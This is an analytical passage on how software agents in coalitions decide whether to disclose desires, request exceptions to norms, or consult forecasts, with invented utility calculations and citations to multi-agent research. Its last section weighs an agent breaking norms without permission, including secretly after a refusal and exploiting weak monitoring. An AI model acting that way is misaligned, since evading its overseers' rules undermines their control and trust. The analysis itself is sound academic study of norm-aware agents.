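In one example, two agents can choose one of six new arrangements or keep the current one. The first agent proposes its favourite, but the second rejects it as worse than the current arrangement. The second then proposes its own favourite, which the first finds no better than the current arrangement. The first agent then offers two arrangements that it ranks joint second. One of them is also the second agent's second choice, and they can agree on it.

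In this example, the agents compromise on what they will accept, but their desires stay the same. Each moves down its own list without reordering it, and would go back to its first choice if its partner left. This matters later because an agent that remembers its first choice can ask for it again when circumstances change.

In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) argue that when an organisation's norms conflict with its members' values, the organisation can revise the norms and the members can reflect on their values. Reflection may change how a member ranks its values or make it aware of a ranking it already had. The organisation may need increasingly rigid or complex norms if members never reflect, but it may end up following passing whims if it always adapts to its members.

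Ajmeri and colleagues also expect that a successful norm can permanently change what members value once enough of them adopt it. They warn that reflection must not undermine autonomy or pluralism, but their paper is a research agenda and does not test how to prevent this. They point out that there is no way yet to measure whether members comply because they have come to believe in a norm or because they fear a sanction.

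A change in values also affects the test for staying in a coalition. Once the newcomer's project had ended, the goals that membership hindered outweighed those it helped by 7 to 6. If the importance of a cool room drops from 4 to 1, the hindered goals total only 4 against 6, and membership passes the test even though the group has offered the newcomer nothing more. A coalition that can make its members care less about what it takes from them will look better by their own calculations, whether or not they are better off.

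As a safeguard, the newcomer can keep its original values on record and repeat the calculation with them. If the calculation favors membership only with the new values, the newcomer should ask what caused the change. It has good reason to update the record if it has found that 21 degrees is comfortable, but not if it is tired of arguing.

An agent that acts for someone else has less freedom to revise values. If a Personal Comfort agent lowers the importance of a cool room because its requests keep failing, it stops representing its user, who may still be too warm. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest that agents consult the person they represent when necessary. A Personal Comfort agent can revise its forecasts and its view of the other agents without asking, but it should ask its user before it changes the target temperature from 18 degrees to 21.

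## Choosing between disclosure and revision

When a norm rules out the act an agent likes best, the agent can tell the coalition what it wants and ask for an exception or a new norm. It can also say nothing and reassess its remaining acts. *Engineering norm aware BDI agents*, which concerns programs that reason from beliefs, desires and intentions, lists three decisions such a program should be able to make: knowingly breaking the norm, adapting its plan to comply (perhaps with extra steps), or choosing another plan for the same goal. None of these involves asking anyone to change the norm.

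The following invented calculation uses the Room agent's four acts to illustrate when asking is worthwhile. It is not a model from the literature.

### What an exception is worth

Suppose that disclosure gets the agent an exception with probability p. It also costs the agent c on average, because other members can use what they learn against it, and the agent bears this cost even if they refuse. Compared with staying silent, the agent gains

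p × (F − B) − c

Here F is the value of the forbidden act and B is the value of the best permitted act. In this example, p = 0.6, c = 0.05, and running both radiators is worth 0.80 in any weather.

If the agent belongs only to the coalition that forbids running both radiators, it can still run one, which is worth 0.74. The net gain from disclosure is then 0.6 × 0.06 − 0.05 = −0.014, so the agent should not disclose. If it also belongs to the coalition that forbids all heating before people arrive, its best permitted act is bringing in corridor air, which is worth 0.50. The net gain rises to 0.6 × 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.13, so the agent should disclose.

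Disclosure breaks even when p, the chance of an exception, equals c ÷ (F − B). If one radiator is still permitted, p would have to be above 83 per cent for disclosure to be worthwhile, but if the only alternative is corridor air, 17 per cent is enough. An agent that can't estimate p precisely may therefore still know what to do. If p is anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, disclosure gains between 0.04 and 0.22 when the alternative is corridor air. When the alternative is one radiator, the result ranges from −0.032 to 0.004, so the better choice depends on p, but the difference is small.

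The calculation requires utilities. Odelstad and Boman's agents can choose the best permitted act from a ranking alone, but a ranking does not show whether the gain from moving from corridor air to two radiators outweighs the disadvantage of being known. The answer also depends on the agent's attitude to risk. Boman and colleagues did not tie their pronouncer to expected utility, because they also wanted to study other decision rules. A pronouncer that considered only the worst case would advise silence under both sets of norms. With corridor air as the fallback, for example, a refusal leaves the agent with 0.45 instead of 0.50.

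### Adding a forecast

Now suppose the agent, still in both coalitions, can get a truthful weather forecast. Doing nothing is worth 0.75 on mild days, which are 40 per cent of days, and 0 on cold ones. As before, the forecast alone raises the agent's expected utility from 0.50 to 0.60.

If the agent gets the forecast and discloses whatever it says, it runs both radiators six times in ten and otherwise uses the forecast to choose between its permitted acts:

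0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.67

The total gain is 0.17, less than the sum of 0.13 and 0.10, because the forecast is useless to an agent that can run both radiators.

The agent could instead hear the forecast first and then decide whether to disclose. On a mild day it can get 0.75 by doing nothing, so an exception would add only 0.05, and disclosure would gain 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.05 = −0.02. It therefore keeps quiet. On a cold day it discloses and expects

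0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.63

Averaged over all days, the agent gets 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.63 = 0.678, a gain of 0.178. Waiting for the forecast adds 0.008 because, on 40 per cent of days, the agent avoids a request that would lose it 0.02.

The Room agent at Villa Wega follows the same order when it checks the badges before calling a new negotiation. That check takes almost no effort. If the forecast cost more than about 0.013, the agent would do better to disclose first and get the forecast only after a refusal, since it would then need it on only 40 per cent of days. The agent should also ask straight away if coalitions dislike late requests and waiting lowers the chance of an exception from 0.6 to below about 0.56.

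### Other probabilities and costs

The table shows the gain over staying silent without a forecast, for an agent in both coalitions and a source that always tells the truth.

| p | c | Disclose, no forecast | Forecast, no disclosure | Disclose whatever the forecast | Disclose only if cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.178 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.106 |
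| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.232 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.202 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.148 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.088 |

If the agent can do only one of the two, disclosure beats the forecast when 0.30p − c is more than 0.10, where p is the chance of an exception and c is the cost of disclosure. If c is 0.05, p must be above 50 per cent. If p is 60 per cent, c must be below 0.08.

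At p = 0.6, the best policy for an agent that can both disclose its desires and revise its assessment depends on how much it loses when others know those desires. If the loss is below 0.03, it should disclose whatever the weather, because even the small improvement it can get on a mild day outweighs the loss. Between 0.03 and 0.18, it should disclose only on cold days. Above 0.18, it should keep its desires private and use the forecast. A strategy-proof rule or a confidential mediator can therefore change whether the agent discloses, as well as how much it loses by disclosing.

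As before, the forecaster with an office on the corridor tells the truth with probability q and otherwise says "mild". With p back at 0.6 and c back at 0.05, the gains are as follows.

| q | Forecast, no disclosure | Disclose whatever the forecast | Disclose only after "cold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.178 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
| 0.75 | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.084 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.110 | −0.011 |

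Waiting for the forecast is the best policy only if q is above about 0.97. Below that, a forecast of "mild" does not justify keeping quiet, because an agent that wrongly believes the day will be mild does nothing and gets 0. The agent should instead disclose regardless of the forecast, and use the forecast only if the coalition refuses. If q is below two thirds, it should ignore the forecast, and disclosure alone gains 0.13.

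The more the agent loses by being known, the more willing it is to rely on the source. At c = 0.10, waiting is best when q is above about 0.88.

The agent's own plans may also affect how honest the source is. In *Coalitional game with opinion exchange* (2017), players exchange opinions about one another's abilities before dividing the group's payoff. The opinions influence the division, so players have a reason to lie. Similarly, if colleagues know that the Room agent asks for exceptions only on cold days, anyone who doesn't want to be asked can say the day is mild. The agent would do better to check a thermometer, or at least not to announce how it will use the answer.

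### What tighter norms change

Joining the coalition that forbids early heating raises the gain from disclosure from −0.014 to 0.13, although neither p nor c has changed. The forbidden act is worth the same as before, but the agent's alternative is now worse, so tight norms favour disclosure.

In this example the norms also make the forecast more valuable. If running one radiator is worth 0.74 in any weather, an agent that is free to do so gains only 0.01 on mild days by doing nothing instead, which makes the forecast worth 0.004 on average. But tightening the norms further does not keep raising the forecast's value. If the agent were also forbidden to do nothing, corridor air would be its only permitted act and the forecast would be worth nothing. Disclosure would still gain 0.13. Revising assessments improves an agent's results only if it has at least two permitted acts.

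So far, p has been the chance that the agent ends up free to run both radiators, however many coalitions have to agree. That chance may fall as norms accumulate. Suppose each of the two coalitions would grant its own exception with probability 0.6, independently of the other, and disclosing to each costs 0.05. Both agree 36 per cent of the time. Another 24 per cent of the time, only the coalition against early heating agrees, and the agent can run one radiator. Asking both therefore gains

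0.36 × 0.30 + 0.24 × 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.066

The agent does better by asking only the coalition that opposes early heating and then running one radiator, which gains 0.6 × 0.24 − 0.05 = 0.094, so asking for the most valuable forbidden act is not always the best choice.

A smaller request may also reveal less. The Room agent, for example, could ask for one radiator without revealing that it would prefer two. An agent that concedes step by step, as in *Coalition Formation*, discloses its desires and revises its assessments gradually, since it reveals part of its ranking with every offer and learns something about the others from every rejection.

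### When asking gives the desire away

The calculation assumed that getting the forecast had no downside, but asking for it can reveal a desire. If a Room agent asks a colleague every morning whether the day will be cold, it is obviously thinking about heating.

Suppose the agent's questions reveal its desire with probability r, and the agent can't tell whether they have. On cold days this makes no difference, because the agent discloses anyway. On mild days, which are 40 per cent of the total, the agent may now be worse off because its desire is known, even though it hasn't asked for anything. The gain from waiting falls to 0.178 − 0.02r. When r is above 0.4, this is less than 0.17, the gain from disclosing whatever the forecast, so the agent does better to ask for the exception on mild days too.

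An agent that never intends to disclose its desires is affected more. If its question always reveals them, it gains 0.05 from the forecast instead of 0.10. The agent can avoid this problem by using a sensor or a public forecast.

### Disclosure that cannot be undone

An agent can't undo a disclosure, but if it stays silent, it can still disclose later. The formula doesn't account for this difference because it treats c as a known average.

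Suppose instead that c is 0 if the coalition is well-meaning, which has a probability of 75 per cent, and 0.20 if it is not. The average is still 0.05. An agent that could find out whether its coalition is well-meaning, perhaps by watching what happens to another member who discloses, would speak only if it is. With corridor air as the alternative, the agent would gain 0.75 × 0.18 = 0.135, hardly more than the 0.13 it gets by speaking at once. With one radiator as the alternative, it would gain 0.75 × 0.036 = 0.027, whereas without that knowledge it should say nothing. Observing the coalition first is therefore most useful to an agent whose norms are loose, and such an agent also loses least by waiting.

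The formula treats the value of the best permitted act as fixed, but silence can lower that value by affecting who stays in the coalition. *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* (2024) studies agents that pool data to train a model when each agent privately knows how good its own data are. If the organiser asks agents about quality and sets contributions by their answers, the coalition in any equilibrium is either empty or consists only of the agent with the worst data. Speaking up would not be enough to prevent this, because the organiser can't check what agents say. But the result shows that private information can destroy a coalition's benefits, including those that a silent member was counting on.

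### Repeated meetings

An exception may last for several meetings. Suppose the agent loses 0.05 by disclosing once, and any exception covers the next n meetings. With one radiator as the alternative, its net gain from disclosing is 0.036n − 0.05, so the request is worth making if an exception would cover at least two meetings, but not if it would cover only one.

This holds only if the harm from disclosure does not recur as the benefit does. If colleagues use what they know at every meeting, for example by demanding a favour each time, the agent loses 0.014 per meeting, however long the exception lasts. The agent should therefore consider whether the benefit or the harm will last longer. Once colleagues know what it wants, however, a further request may reveal nothing new, so the agent should then make requests that it would previously have kept to itself.

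A joining agent may also be able to choose what to ask for. Lybäck argues that some coalition agreements should stay loose because turning them into norms could make members conform too much and weaken the team. An agreement about the next month's heating, for example, may be easier to get than a new norm, and members who regret it can let it lapse.

### Misjudging the chance of an exception

The agent may be most wrong about p, which depends on other members' desires and on how the coalition decides. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* describes a voting rule under which members can move to a new coalition around a compromise only if at least a set number of them approve. If the vote succeeds, those who approved move and the rest stay.

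A similar quorum for exceptions would greatly affect the chance of getting one. Suppose three other members vote on the Room agent's request, and each independently approves with probability 0.7. The chance of an exception is 97 per cent if one approval is enough, 78 per cent if two are needed and 34 per cent if the vote must be unanimous. Disclosure is worthwhile under all three rules if the alternative is corridor air, but only under the first if the alternative is one radiator. An agent that knows its colleagues well but has misread the voting rule can still make the wrong choice. These figures would be unreliable if members followed one another's votes.

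For an agent with only corridor air to fall back on, overestimating p does less harm than underestimating it. If the agent believes that p is 0.6 when it is really 0.1, it discloses and loses 0.02. If it believes that p is 0.1 when it is really 0.6, it stays silent and misses a gain of 0.13. Under tight norms, an unsure agent should therefore lean towards asking, unless it suspects that it has also underestimated c.

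An agent that never asks also gets little evidence about p. Suppose it thinks the coalition is equally likely to refuse every request or to grant three in ten. The average chance of success is 0.15, so a single request loses 0.005 on average. But if the coalition grants it, the agent knows that further requests will succeed three times in ten and are worth 0.04 each, even if each does the agent as much harm as the first. Over ten further meetings, trying once gains at least 0.15 × 10 × 0.04 − 0.005 = 0.055. The agent can get some of the same evidence with less harm to itself by watching how the coalition answers other members.

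### Breaking the norm instead

If members can break norms, an agent in both coalitions can also run one radiator without permission. With an expected sanction of 0.10 per broken norm, as before, the agent gets 0.64, a gain of 0.14. This is slightly more than the 0.13 gained from disclosure alone, but less than the gain from combining disclosure with a truthful forecast.

The agent could also ask first and break the norm if the coalition refuses, which would gain 0.186. But after refusing, the coalition knows what to watch for. If it then notices every violation instead of half of them, the expected sanction doubles to 0.20 and the gain falls to 0.146. An agent that plans to break the norm in secret therefore has a reason not to ask, and a coalition that monitors poorly may receive few requests even if it answers them fairly.

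Breaking the norm openly, as in the civil disobedience that Slavkovik and colleagues describe, is a form of disclosure. By accepting the sanction and the disadvantages of having its desires known, the agent shows how much it values the forbidden act. Colleagues may find this more convincing than a request the agent could make without losing anything.
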